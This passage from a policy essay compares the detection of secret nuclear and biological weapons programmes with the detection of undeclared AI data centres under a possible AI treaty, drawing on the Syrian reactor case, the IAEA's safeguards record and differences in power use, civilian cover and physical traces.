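Analysts can also see a secret site without recognising it. Narang recounts that American and Israeli analysts had seen Syria's reactor building in satellite images for years. It was undefended, had no suspicious traffic and was surrounded by litter, so they took it for an abandoned structure. They learned what it was in March 2007, when Israeli agents copied files from a Syrian official's laptop. Israel destroyed it that September, probably weeks before the reactor received its fuel.

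An analysis in Good Authority, a political science publication, found that since the 1960s intelligence agencies have underestimated nuclear programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated them. The agencies were less accurate about larger and more complex programmes. This is consistent with the finding that large data centres are easier to spot, because an agency can know that a site exists and still misjudge how far the work inside has progressed.

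The IAEA's record supports the earlier conclusion that hidden facilities are harder to verify than declared ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under the agency's standard safeguards. Inspectors at such facilities aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. But these safeguards were not designed to find secret facilities, and they missed those in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

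After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, many states accepted an Additional Protocol that lets International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visit almost any location. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol, and inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites there. At least some of the visits to these sites followed tips from other governments, and the IAEA apparently needs such tips.

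### What the record leaves out

The five cases show that concealment costs did not stop these governments, but they can't show how many others were deterred, because a government that decided a secret programme would cost too much may have left no trace. Narang's list of ten hiders would be the same whether 30 other governments had been deterred, a success rate of three in four, or none had. Narang does cite research by Nicholas Miller which finds that the threat of American sanctions deterred many states from starting a programme.

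Programmes that nobody found are missing too, and including them would lengthen the average time to detection. Few nuclear programmes may fall into this group, because a state that wants its bomb to deter others or bring prestige has to let others know about it. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid, as de Klerk did. A state with a secret lead in AI might have no such reason to reveal it.

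### Enrichment plants, laboratories and data centres

A data centre is in some ways harder to hide than the facilities in these cases and in other ways easier.

| | Centrifuge plant like Fordow | Biological weapons laboratory | Data centre with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Underground halls for 3,000 machines | One building or part of a vaccine plant | A large site with heavy cooling equipment |
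| Power | Probably around 1 megawatt or less | Similar to civilian laboratories | About 130 megawatts |
| Staff | Specialist engineers and operators | Scientists and technicians; tens of thousands across the Soviet programme | Few to run the site; perhaps 1,000 for the whole programme |
| Civilian cover | Reactor fuel, but only if declared | Vaccines and medicines | Cloud computing and almost any business |
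| Physical traces | Uranium particles | Pathogens, sometimes an outbreak | Almost none once the chips have gone |

The largest difference is in power use. A centrifuge plant that could make a few bombs' worth of uranium uses less than a hundredth of the electricity of the data centre in the table, so Iran could put one inside a mountain without building a power station. A cluster of 1,000 H100s uses a little over a megawatt, which is closer to the centrifuge plant. But power use alone is not a reliable way to detect a secret programme. Iraq's calutrons used a great deal of electricity, and foreign intelligence still missed their purpose, partly because nobody expected a state to revive a method from the 1940s.

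Dependence on foreign suppliers also helps the verifier of an AI agreement. Iraq could avoid foreign suppliers by making worse equipment at home, and South Africa developed its own enrichment method. A state without advanced chip factories currently has no comparable way to replace imported frontier chips.

A secret AI programme has better civilian cover than a secret nuclear one. States have almost no peaceful reason to hide an enrichment plant, so discovering one is nearly proof of a violation. An undeclared cluster might belong to a company that wanted to avoid paperwork, and its chips have ordinary commercial uses. Biopreparat's laboratories had similar cover, because vaccine research gave their weapons work a plausible explanation. AI work also leaves less physical evidence. Inspectors who reach a suspected nuclear site years late can still swab the walls for uranium, whereas a building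 that once housed AI chips may show that it had a lot of power and cooling but not what the chips computed.
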